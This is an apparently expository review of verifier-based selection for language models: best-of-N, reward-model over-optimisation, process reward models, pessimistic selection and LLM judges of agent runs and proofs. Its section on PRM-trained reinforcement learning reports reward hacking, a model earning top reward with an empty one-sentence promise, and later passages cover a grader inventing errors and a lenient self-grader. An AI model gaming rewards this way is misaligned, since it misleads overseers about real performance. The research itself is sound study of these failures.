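Suppose that a model's solutions to one problem fall into three groups:

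| Kind of solution | Share of samples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10% | 0.90 |
| Wrong, with a persuasive error | 2% | 0.95 |
| Wrong in other ways | 88% | low |

Best-of-N returns a right answer if the pool contains at least one right solution and no persuasive error. The probability that N samples include no persuasive error is 0.98^N. But some of these pools contain only low-scoring solutions, which happens with probability 0.88^N, and the answer is then wrong as well. The accuracy of best-of-N is therefore

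0.98^N − 0.88^N.

| N | Accuracy of best-of-N | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 54% | 65% |
| 17 | 60% | 83% |
| 100 | 13% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | nearly 0% | nearly 100% |

Accuracy peaks at 17 samples. With 100, an average of ten solutions are right, but there is an 87% chance that the samples also include a wrong one that scores higher. An ordinary test of the verifier would hardly reveal this problem, because 88 of every 90 wrong solutions score below the right ones, so the verifier correctly orders 98% of the pairs of right and wrong solutions.

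If a share r of all solutions are right and a share w are wrong but outscore every right one, best-of-N picks a right solution with probability (1 − w)^N − (1 − w − r)^N. For any w above zero, this probability falls toward zero as N grows. Real scores overlap more than in this example, but a similar rule applies. The winner comes from roughly the top 1/N of scores, so as N grows, accuracy depends on the share of right answers among the highest scores. If 70% of the solutions in the top thousandth are right, best-of-N with about 1,000 samples will be right about 70% of the time, however well the verifier ranks the rest.

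### True reward that rises and then falls

The standard measurements of this effect come from an OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models that predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of the labels to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used a proxy to choose among n responses and checked the gold model's score for the chosen response.

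As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The researchers call this *over-optimisation*. They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far selection moves the output away from what the model would normally write. For best-of-n it is

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 1.4 for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. With d as the square root of this number, the gold score closely followed

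d × (α − β × d),

where α describes the early gain and β the later damage. The peak is at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.00 with about 150 samples and drops to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more comparisons reached higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When a larger model wrote the responses, selection improved the gold score less, but the score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

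Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to selection picking responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length even where it no longer helps. Random noise in the scores cannot explain the fall. Suppose that the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average. The top-scoring response tends to be worse than its score suggests, but responses with higher proxy scores are still better on average.

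The gold model only imitates human judgement, and the experiment used general instructions and GPT-3 models. But *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports the same limit with newer models. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the paper identifies the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. This peak reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases it by only 41%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M fitted badly in every setting, so collecting more labels raises the peak only slowly.

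### Choosing less greedily

In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply this *winner's curse* to best-of-N, where the top score tends to go to a candidate that the verifier overrates. They examine *soft best-of-N*, which picks the winner by the kind of random draw that Yu, Li and Wang tried for prefixes, with probabilities proportional to

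e^(λ × score).

With a very large λ, soft best-of-N becomes ordinary best-of-N. A pool of 100 from the example above might contain ten right solutions, two persuasive errors and 88 others that score 0.10. Ordinary best-of-N picks a persuasive error. With λ = 10, soft best-of-N picks a right solution 75% of the time, because the right solutions score nearly as high as the persuasive errors and outnumber them five to one.

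To test the method under controlled conditions, the researchers generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy score equal to the true score except among the top 5% of responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. In a second test, with trained proxies, tuning λ usually preserved the peak reward. When a proxy was always misleading, the best setting was λ = 0, which picks a response at random.

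Finding the best λ, or the best N, requires some responses with known true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as N grows, which would make this search easy. The theorem holds if the share of right answers rises and then falls with the score, but not for every pattern. For example, if the right answers are the responses that score between the 50th and 60th percentiles or between the 99.9th and 99.99th, the accuracy of best-of-N is 11% with 2 samples, 1% with 10 and 70% with 2,500. A developer should therefore try a wide range of values instead of stopping at the first decline.

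An experiment on simulated robots gives a more modest estimate of the benefit. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied best-of-N in models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately added errors to this simulator, such as noise in the predicted positions of objects or an arm that responded too strongly.

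On average, over all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, the flawed verifier still helped. Going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with an exact simulator. But in one group of tasks, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. The difference was six runs out of 50, and the researchers singled out this group because it showed this decline.

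Soft selection among 75 candidates raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% when the simulated arm responded too strongly, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% when the positions were noisy. No single setting was best for every error. Rejecting every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe didn't solve the problem either. When Khattar and colleagues applied this rule to saved decisions, the number of unsafe movements that passed the filter and were selected rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75.

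### Doubting unusual candidates

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why no choice of N is fully satisfactory. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-N falls short of a good reference strategy by at most

C/N + ε × √N.

In the sum C/N + ε√N, N is the number of samples, C is larger when the model seldom writes the answers that the reference strategy would give, and ε is the verifier's typical error. As N grows, the first term shrinks because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second grows because the pool collects more candidates that the verifier overrates. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 1.03 for 10 samples, 0.20 for 100 and 1.00 for 10,000. N controls both the amount of searching and the trust in the verifier, and in some cases even the best N provably does worse than another method could.

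Their alternative gives each candidate the weight

max(0, (score − c)/β),

where β sets the degree of caution and the program chooses c so that the average weight is 1. The program then goes through the candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Because the weight grows in a straight line, a slightly higher score brings only a slightly better chance. In the opening example, with 0.10 as the low score and β = 0.05, c is about 0.49. A right solution then has a weight of 8.2, a persuasive error 9.2 and the rest zero, so the method returns a right answer about 82% of the time. Enlarging the pool further doesn't change this figure.

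The researchers call the method *pessimism* because it treats a rare, high-scoring candidate as a likely mistake. The table shows its effect on GSM8K as the percentage change in accuracy from that of a single solution by the small model Phi-3-Mini. Both methods could use up to 8,192 samples.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
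| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented the loss with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the two best. Many of the differences on other benchmarks were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers used the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues suspect pessimism would help more where answers can be partly right, since their theory predicts that best-of-N does nearly as well when answers are either right or wrong.

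This kind of pessimism doesn't account for what makes a candidate unusual. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure how unfamiliar each response is. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on the solver's typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar kinds of responses, and the program subtracts a multiple of the error from each response's score. Training requires problems but not their correct answers.

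The researchers trained this network on GSM8K and used it with the OASST reward model to choose among responses by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512. BBH-Hard consists of difficult problems outside mathematics.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
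| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response worked best. Scores there were very low, and using the reward model brought accuracy down to 1.7%.

In one example, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the question asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. The correct answer is 200 − 100 = 100. A long response with numbered steps halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and got 50. The reward model ranked this response first among 1,000, and the penalty for unfamiliar responses moved it down to 996th. But the response also ignored the required answer format, which could be enough to make it look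 unfamiliar, so some of the improvement may come from filtering out badly formatted answers. The penalty would miss an error that the solver makes often and writes in its usual style, because the response would look familiar.

Accuracy depended on which activations the network imitated. When Yu and colleagues had it imitate the reward model's activations, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.0%, compared with at most 74.9% when it imitated random features. A larger network imitated the activations more closely but did slightly worse than a small one. The researchers think the larger network also became too good at reproducing unusual responses.

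### Several verifiers at once

An *ensemble* scores each candidate with several verifiers and combines the results, for example by taking the lowest score. A wrong solution then wins only if every verifier overrates it. Suppose that in the opening example, a second verifier also gives right solutions 0.90 but overrates a random 2% of samples, independently of the first. Both verifiers would overrate only 0.04% of samples, and accuracy with 100 samples would rise from 13% to 96%. But if the second verifier overrates half of the errors that the first overrates, accuracy would rise to only 37%.

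The benefit of using several verifiers depends on how much their mistakes overlap, and language models often make the same mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of ensembles. Coste and colleagues report in their title that ensembles "help mitigate" over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues report in theirs that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it.

### Rewording, swapped questions and false assumptions

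The remedies described so far leave the verifier unchanged. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) looked for the kinds of wrong solution that PRMs overrate. In March 2026 they tested two open 7-billion-parameter PRMs, one from Qwen and one from Skywork. They used GPT-4o to alter ProcessBench solutions or their questions, checked the alterations, and measured how much each one changed the PRM's score.

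Some changes left the reasoning intact and should barely affect a sound PRM's score. "Compute the sum of the first three terms" might become "Add the initial three numbers together". Other changes should lower the score sharply. The researchers attached a solution about a man's walk to work to a question about the length of a rope. They also changed the numbers in a question without changing the solution, or inserted an assumption that nothing in the problem supported, such as that two unknown numbers were both greater than 20.

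| Alteration | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer text | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter text | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| False assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |

Rewording barely changed either PRM's scores, so these models don't seem to favor long answers as earlier reward models did. Real errors affected the scores unevenly. Qwen's PRM often left the score almost unchanged when a solution belonged to another question. It scored many solutions with a false assumption far lower, but missed a substantial share of them. Skywork's PRM usually changed its score only slightly in response to false assumptions.

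Tiwari and colleagues report partly inconsistent results for unrelated questions. They write that Skywork's PRM reliably penalises the mismatch, most often by about 0.8, but the average in their table is 0.20. It is therefore unclear which PRM handles such cases better.

A solver that misreads a question in effect adds a solution to a different question to the candidate pool. That solution may be clear and consistent from start to finish. If it is, a PRM that mainly checks whether each step fits the previous ones will not detect the error.

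When the researchers changed the numbers in the question, the solution stayed exactly as fluent as before, but the score from Qwen's PRM fell by 0.85 on average. The PRM evidently compares some details with the question, but not reliably enough to detect every mismatch. The researchers' conclusion that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning is therefore too strong, at least for Qwen's model.

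### Rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%

Tiwari and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, with PRM scores as the only reward. If the scores measured good reasoning, the model should have given more right answers as its rewards rose.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With Qwen's 7B PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, and because the reward was the lowest step score, each step in a real solution was another chance to lose points.

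The Skywork PRM instead encouraged elaborate but faulty solutions. To find out how much of the reward came from style, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems. Before training, solutions had scored 0.246 on average. After training they scored 0.641, and rewording lowered this to 0.472. The part of the gain that disappeared was therefore

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%.

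The remaining 57% persisted after rewording, but it didn't reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero. The PRM may have been rewarding approaches that looked suitable but didn't work. In a separate test, artificial strings of text also raised the scores of flawed solutions, mainly with the smallest PRM.

These results come from only two families of PRM. The model being trained was also very small for AIME problems and almost never produced a right answer that the PRM could have rewarded, so a stronger model might have improved at first.

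Training also exploits a verifier's flaws far more than choosing among a few samples does. Best-of-8 chooses among eight ordinary samples from the model. If the model writes an empty one-sentence answer once in 100,000 attempts, that answer will almost never be among the eight. Reinforcement learning can make it more likely at every step until the model writes nothing else. The experiment shows which flaws exist in these PRMs and what happens when a system fully exploits them, but not how often they affect an ordinary best-of-N choice.

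The two PRMs failed in opposite ways. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining verifiers with complementary weaknesses, but they did not test this. A score for progress could penalise the empty promise, and a check of each step could penalise some of the elaborate errors.

### Too much credit for wrong steps

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) traces part of the problem to the training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. Most faulty solutions begin with several good steps, so a PRM is trained on far more good steps than bad ones. Training usually treats each step as a separate yes-or-no question, and a model can do well by answering "correct" when uncertain. On PRMBench, Qwen's 7B PRM accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but also 69.3% of the wrong ones.

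The researchers argue that accepting wrong solutions does more harm than rejecting right ones. Suppose that a verifier only accepts or rejects, and that best-of-N picks at random from the accepted solutions. If a share p of all solutions is right, and the verifier accepts every right solution and a share α of the wrong ones, accuracy approaches

p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

as N grows. With p = 10% and α = 5%, the limit is 69%, and further samples can't raise it. A verifier that rejects many right solutions but never accepts a wrong one has no such limit, because one of the right solutions will eventually pass.

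This contrast holds only for a verifier that makes one kind of mistake. If the verifier in the example also rejects half of the right solutions, the limit falls from 69% to 53%. Reducing false acceptances therefore helps only if the verifier doesn't reject too many right solutions as a result.

Their remedy, called PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps after the same prefix, one correct and one wrong. With s as the difference between the correct step's score and the wrong step's score, training minimises

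−log(1 / (1 + e^(−s))),

which pushes the correct step above the wrong one. If the two score 0.85 and 0.80, ordinary training pushes the second score hard towards zero, although the two steps may have most of their reasoning in common. PRISM only widens the gap between them.

PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To get more without new labelling, the researchers took later steps from the same solution and presented them too early. For example, the final root of a quadratic equation may be correct but not follow from the first line of the solution. This produced about 220,000 pairs. Training started with easy pairs and moved to harder ones.

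On PRMBench, the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps that it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. A correct step went from being 1.4 times as likely to pass as a wrong one to 1.9 times as likely. An ordinary PRM with a stricter threshold would also accept fewer wrong steps and reject more correct ones, but PRISM balanced the two kinds of mistake better across the thresholds that the researchers tried. Both parts of the method contributed, since ordinary training on the enlarged data lowered false acceptances only to 67.0%, and training on pairs from a small set of 12,000 lowered them to 61.1%.

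Two choices may limit the method. A PRM trained to reject steps that come too early may penalise solvers that legitimately skip steps. The training set also excluded every pair in which the original PRM scored the wrong step above the correct one, because such pairs made training unstable. These persuasive errors do the most harm in best-of-N.

The ProcessBench score rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K, hardly changed on MATH (77.2 to 77.0) and fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench.

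PRISM did better when used to select answers, with reported improvements of up to 33% in best-of-N and up to 22% in guided beam search. The gains were clearest when the solver came from a different model family than the PRM. But this version of best-of-N is a vote weighted by the PRM's scores, so one overrated solution is less likely to win than when the highest score alone decides. As a reward for training a 1.5B model, PRISM raised accuracy from 31.2% with the original PRM to 42.5% on GSM8K, and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH-500, but accuracy fell from 5.0% to 4.0% on a set of olympiad problems.

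## Language models judging agent runs on Terminal-Bench

An agent's run is much longer than a mathematical solution and contains commands, their output, error messages and edited files. Two successful runs may leave different files behind, so a plurality vote has no matching answers to count. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had an ordinary language model compare whole runs, without training it for this task.

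The main test was Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. A hidden grader then checks the result. In one task, the agent receives a slow database query and must write a faster one that gives the same output.

When Kwok and colleagues pooled the runs of every agent on the public leaderboard, 98.9% of the tasks, all but one, had at least one successful run. Selection has less room to improve results when all the runs come from a single agent. A single run by GPT-5.5 succeeded 83.1% of the time, and at least one of its five runs succeeded on 92.1% of the tasks.

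### Scores between the whole numbers

An ordinary language model judge gives each run a whole-number score, such as 4 out of 5. On Terminal-Bench, this produced a tie in 27% of comparisons. Before the model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score, and these probabilities contain more information than the score alone.

For example, a judge might give run A a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4. For run B, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.1. The most likely score is 5 for both, so an ordinary judge scores them equally. The expected scores are 4.6 for A and 4.9 for B, so B ranks higher.

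Kwok and colleagues used 20 score levels, written as letters so that the program could read their probabilities. They averaged the expected score over C criteria and K repeated evaluations:

R = (1 / (C × K)) × Σ p(level) × value(level),

where the sum runs over all criteria, repeats and levels. The three criteria were whether the run met every requirement, whether the output had the right form, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. Unlike a generative PRM, which judges each step, the model scores the run as a whole. It also only reads the runs, whereas later certificate-based methods run checks on them.

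Two runs of the database task show what the finer scores add. In the successful one, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with that of the new query. In the other, the agent gave up waiting, copied the database, added indexes to the copy to speed it up, and used the copy's output for the comparison. Indexes can change the order of tied rows, so this check was unsound, and the new query failed the hidden test. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, noticed the problem but described it in mild terms, calling the better run "slightly cleaner". Kwok and colleagues repeated the comparison 100 times with each scoring method:

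| Scoring method | Successful run higher | Tie | Failed run higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking its ties by coin toss would have given the ordinary judge about 56 right choices, so the expected scores did contain useful information. However, they sometimes ranked the failed run first, which the ordinary judge never did.

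The judge's accuracy across many pairs of one successful and one failed run rose from 73.1% with one score token to 77.5% with 20. Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Each of the three criteria alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%. These gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

The method needs token probabilities, which the companies behind some of the strongest models don't provide. Kwok and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash read the analysis and scored the runs. A single evaluation with this setup was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. With 16 evaluations, the figures were 81.2% and 79.1%. Repetition helped the whole-number scores more because it broke their ties.

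### A ring of comparisons, then the leaders

The judge always sees two runs together, and comparing all pairs among 20 runs takes 190 comparisons. The *probabilistic pivot tournament* reduces this number in three stages:

1. Place the N runs in a random ring and compare each run with its neighbours. Every run appears once in the first position and once in the second.
2. Take the k runs with the best average results as leaders, or pivots.
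3. Compare every other run with each leader, and the leaders with one another. Return the run with the best average over all its comparisons.

The number of comparisons is at most

N + k × (N − k) + k × (k − 1)/2.

With N = 20 and k = 3, this gives 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons. The program can skip pairs it has already compared in the ring. The saving matters only for large pools, since five runs form just ten pairs.

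A comparison doesn't simply produce a winner. After rescaling R to lie between 0 and 1, the program gives run i a share of

1 / (1 + e^(−(R_i − R_j)))

and gives run j the rest. The scores of 4.6 and 4.9 become 0.90 and 0.975, so run B gets 0.52 and run A 0.48. Even the largest possible difference gives the better run only 0.73, which keeps one mistaken verdict from deciding the outcome.

With 20 runs per task, a randomly chosen run succeeded 52.6% of the time. The tournament raised this to 66.2% with three leaders and 67.1% with nine, while comparing all pairs gave 67.4%. An earlier pairwise method, V1, reached 65.6% with slightly fewer comparisons than the three-leader tournament. On 89 tasks, these selectors differ by less than two tasks, so the tournament's main advantage is that it requires fewer comparisons than the all-pairs method.

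The judging still takes considerable computation. With three criteria and eight repeats, each comparison takes 24 evaluations, so 74 comparisons take 1,776. The judge must read two complete runs for each evaluation.

### From 83.1% to 86.5%

With five GPT-5.5 runs per task, selection raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. The best leaderboard entry that Kwok and colleagues list scored 84.7%. The gain amounts to about three tasks, or a little over a third of the gap between 83.1% and the 92.1% ceiling.

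A judge that is right on 78% of pairs can achieve this because many of its errors do no harm. If all five runs succeed or all five fail, the choice doesn't matter. If four succeed, the judge only has to avoid ranking the one failure first. The hard case is a single success among five runs. If its comparisons with the four failures were independent, the successful run would win all of them 0.78^4 = 37% of the time, nearly twice the 20% chance of picking it at random. Real errors are less independent, because a failed run that looks successful tends to win every comparison.

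For each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the pool contained one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. On average, 76.1% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 78.2% of the selected ones. The highest possible rate for selection was 84.4%. Always using Claude Opus 4.5 would have given 76.8%, so selection added only 1.4 points.

Kwok and colleagues also propose using the score to monitor a run in progress. The rank correlation between the score and the number of steps taken was 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77 in failed runs, so the score usually rises in failed runs too. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will succeed.

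### Comparing one aspect at a time

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) goes further in splitting the judgement into criteria. Eight solutions enter a knockout tournament, and five prompted judges vote on each match. Each judge considers one aspect, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge, and can declare no preference.

The researchers tested whether the benefit came from comparing solutions or from splitting the question. In one alternative, the same five judges approved or rejected each solution on its own. In another, the researchers asked a judge five times which solution was better, without specifying an aspect. The table gives the results for solutions by GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini as the judge. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, and the chess task is to complete a legal move.

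| Selection method | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| General comparison, five times | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% |
| Separate approval on five aspects | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% |
| Comparison on five aspects | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% |

General comparison did worse than separate approval on every set. Comparing two solutions helped only when each judge had a specific question to answer. Five answers to the same general question probably share more mistakes than answers to different questions do.

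A knockout can eliminate a good solution in the first round, but the draw had a modest effect. Over five random draws, accuracy on AIME ranged from 80.7% to 84.0%. The seven matches take 70 judge calls, compared with 40 for separate approval, because each judge evaluates each match in both orders. The prompts are also longer, so the knockout can use about four times as many input tokens.

### Does the judge select or solve?

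GPT-5-mini scored 53.3% on AIME when it solved each problem eight times itself and took a vote. It picked right answers from GPT-5.2's solutions far more often than that, so the solutions must have helped. Selecting among solutions from the small model Qwen3-8B, it also raised accuracy from 21.3% under voting to 31.3%, but having GPT-5-mini answer the questions itself would have worked better.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates these two cases by running each judge twice, once with the candidate answers and once without them. The difference in accuracy is the *selection increment*. In the experiments, Qwen3.5-27B made eight attempts at each multiple-choice question about long videos. On one benchmark, Video-Holmes, the vote was right 58.9% of the time and coverage was 78.8%.

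| Judge | Answering alone | Choosing among eight | Increment in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | 19.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | 17.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | 7.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | 2.5 |

The weakest judge gained the most from the candidates but still did worse than the vote, so a large gain doesn't make a judge worth using. Only the two strongest judges beat the vote, and much of their accuracy came from being able to answer the questions themselves.

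On another benchmark, TempCompass, Muse Spark raised accuracy from 79.2% with the vote to 87.2%. It did about one point better when answering alone, so the gain is not clear evidence of successful selection. Some of its choices weren't among the candidates, and counting those as wrong lowered its selection accuracy to 83.3%. On VRBench, where the vote was right 91% of the time, both of the strongest judges lowered accuracy.

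The paper advises skipping the judge when voting is already close to its limit, and otherwise using one that is clearly stronger than the solver and comes from a different family. If that judge doesn't beat the vote, the developer should use either the vote or the judge's own answer. The choice is different for agent runs, because a judge that only reads the runs can't carry out the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also older and smaller than GPT-5.5, whose runs it judged, so its gain on Terminal-Bench probably came from selecting better runs.

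### Order, length and family

*Position bias* is a preference for a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured it in 21 judges by presenting each pair of candidates in both orders. An unbiased judge picks the first position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from this by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Reasoning models and the strongest general models were less biased than small ones.

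In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second position when it compared summaries. The order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. It chose the second position in both orders on 794 of them and the first position in both orders on only one. The order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict on 142 pairs, and its preference for the second position was much weaker.

The direction of the bias can also change with the material being judged. Guan and Du found that GPT-5-mini chose the first position in 35% of comparisons between GPT-5.2's HMMT solutions, but in 68% of comparisons between Qwen3-8B's. A fixed correction for each judge would therefore fail. Guan and Du instead ask the judge in both orders and pick at random if the verdicts disagree. Kwok and colleagues' ring takes less compute, but it balances positions only on average and against different opponents. In the later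 comparisons, their published procedure lists the leader second each time. If the prompt keeps that order, a judge that favours the second position will favour the leaders.

*Verbosity bias* is a preference for longer answers. Norman and colleagues measure it as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. This measure can overstate the bias, since longer answers are sometimes more complete. A cleaner test is to add text without adding content, which hardly changed the scores of two PRMs in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. A developer can also favor brevity directly. When Guan and Du added a conciseness judge with three votes, the selected mathematical solutions became 8% to 16% shorter, and accuracy fell by at most three problems.

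A judge's tendency to favor its own model family matters most when the candidates come from different models. The SWE-bench pool included a Gemini model, and the judge was also Gemini, so this bias could have affected the choice. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) avoids the problem by using GPT-5.1 to compare only answers that GPT-5.1 wrote. No candidate then benefits from family bias, but the judge may still share the solver's misconceptions, as Jin and colleagues found with medical images. In *Selecting or Solving?*, a Qwen model that judged its own attempts on TempCompass agreed with their plurality answer 95.1% of the time and gained less than one point over the vote, a difference within the noise.

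### Grading proofs

As with agent runs, a plurality vote can't choose among proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade them without a reference solution. Mathematical experts gave sample proofs a score of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The grader learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's problems and then predict the score. Its reward was

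1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

Under this reward, a grader that gives a bad proof the right score earns full marks even if it invents the error it reports. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a right score with an invented error could earn nothing.

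The meta-verifier's average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores were as accurate as before. Training had rewarded the grader for high ratings from this same meta-verifier, so part of the rise may be over-optimisation.

The model that wrote the proofs was too lenient when it graded them. Shao and colleagues trained it to assess itself honestly by basing 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the assessment. A worthless proof could still earn 0.24 if the model described its flaws accurately, but earned nothing if the model claimed it was perfect.

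For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times. It then revised the proofs with the highest average scores, using eight gradings of each and favouring gradings that reported problems. It repeated this up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 gradings. Experts judged that the final proofs fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave those for the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, 118 of 120 points.

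Requiring a proof to pass all 64 gradings is a strong test for errors that the grader sometimes detects. If the grader detects a flaw 10% of the time, a flawed proof passes all 64 with probability 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. If it never detects the flaw, all 64 gradings are useless. The rule can also reject correct proofs. If each grading has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a correct proof passes all 64 only 27% of the time.

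Some grading errors persist when the grading is repeated. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 grade 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems. All 48 proofs had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Its accuracy was 85%, even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Taking a majority vote over five gradings or giving GPT-5 a correct solution didn't fix this.

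A grader can also pass some tests without understanding any mathematics. On one benchmark, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that accepted a proof only if it contained a row of dashes and the problem didn't mention a triangle. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often failed at geometry and the models that wrote the best proofs separated sections with dashes.

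Neither pairwise comparison nor separate grading was consistently better at choosing a proof, so Mahdavi and colleagues combined them. For one olympiad problem, a knockout of pairwise comparisons reduced 256 proofs to 16, and the judge then graded each of the 16 proofs 32 times. This takes 240 comparisons and 512 gradings, whereas grading all 256 proofs 32 times each would take 8,192 gradings. The combined method picked a correct proof half the time, while the baseline never did.

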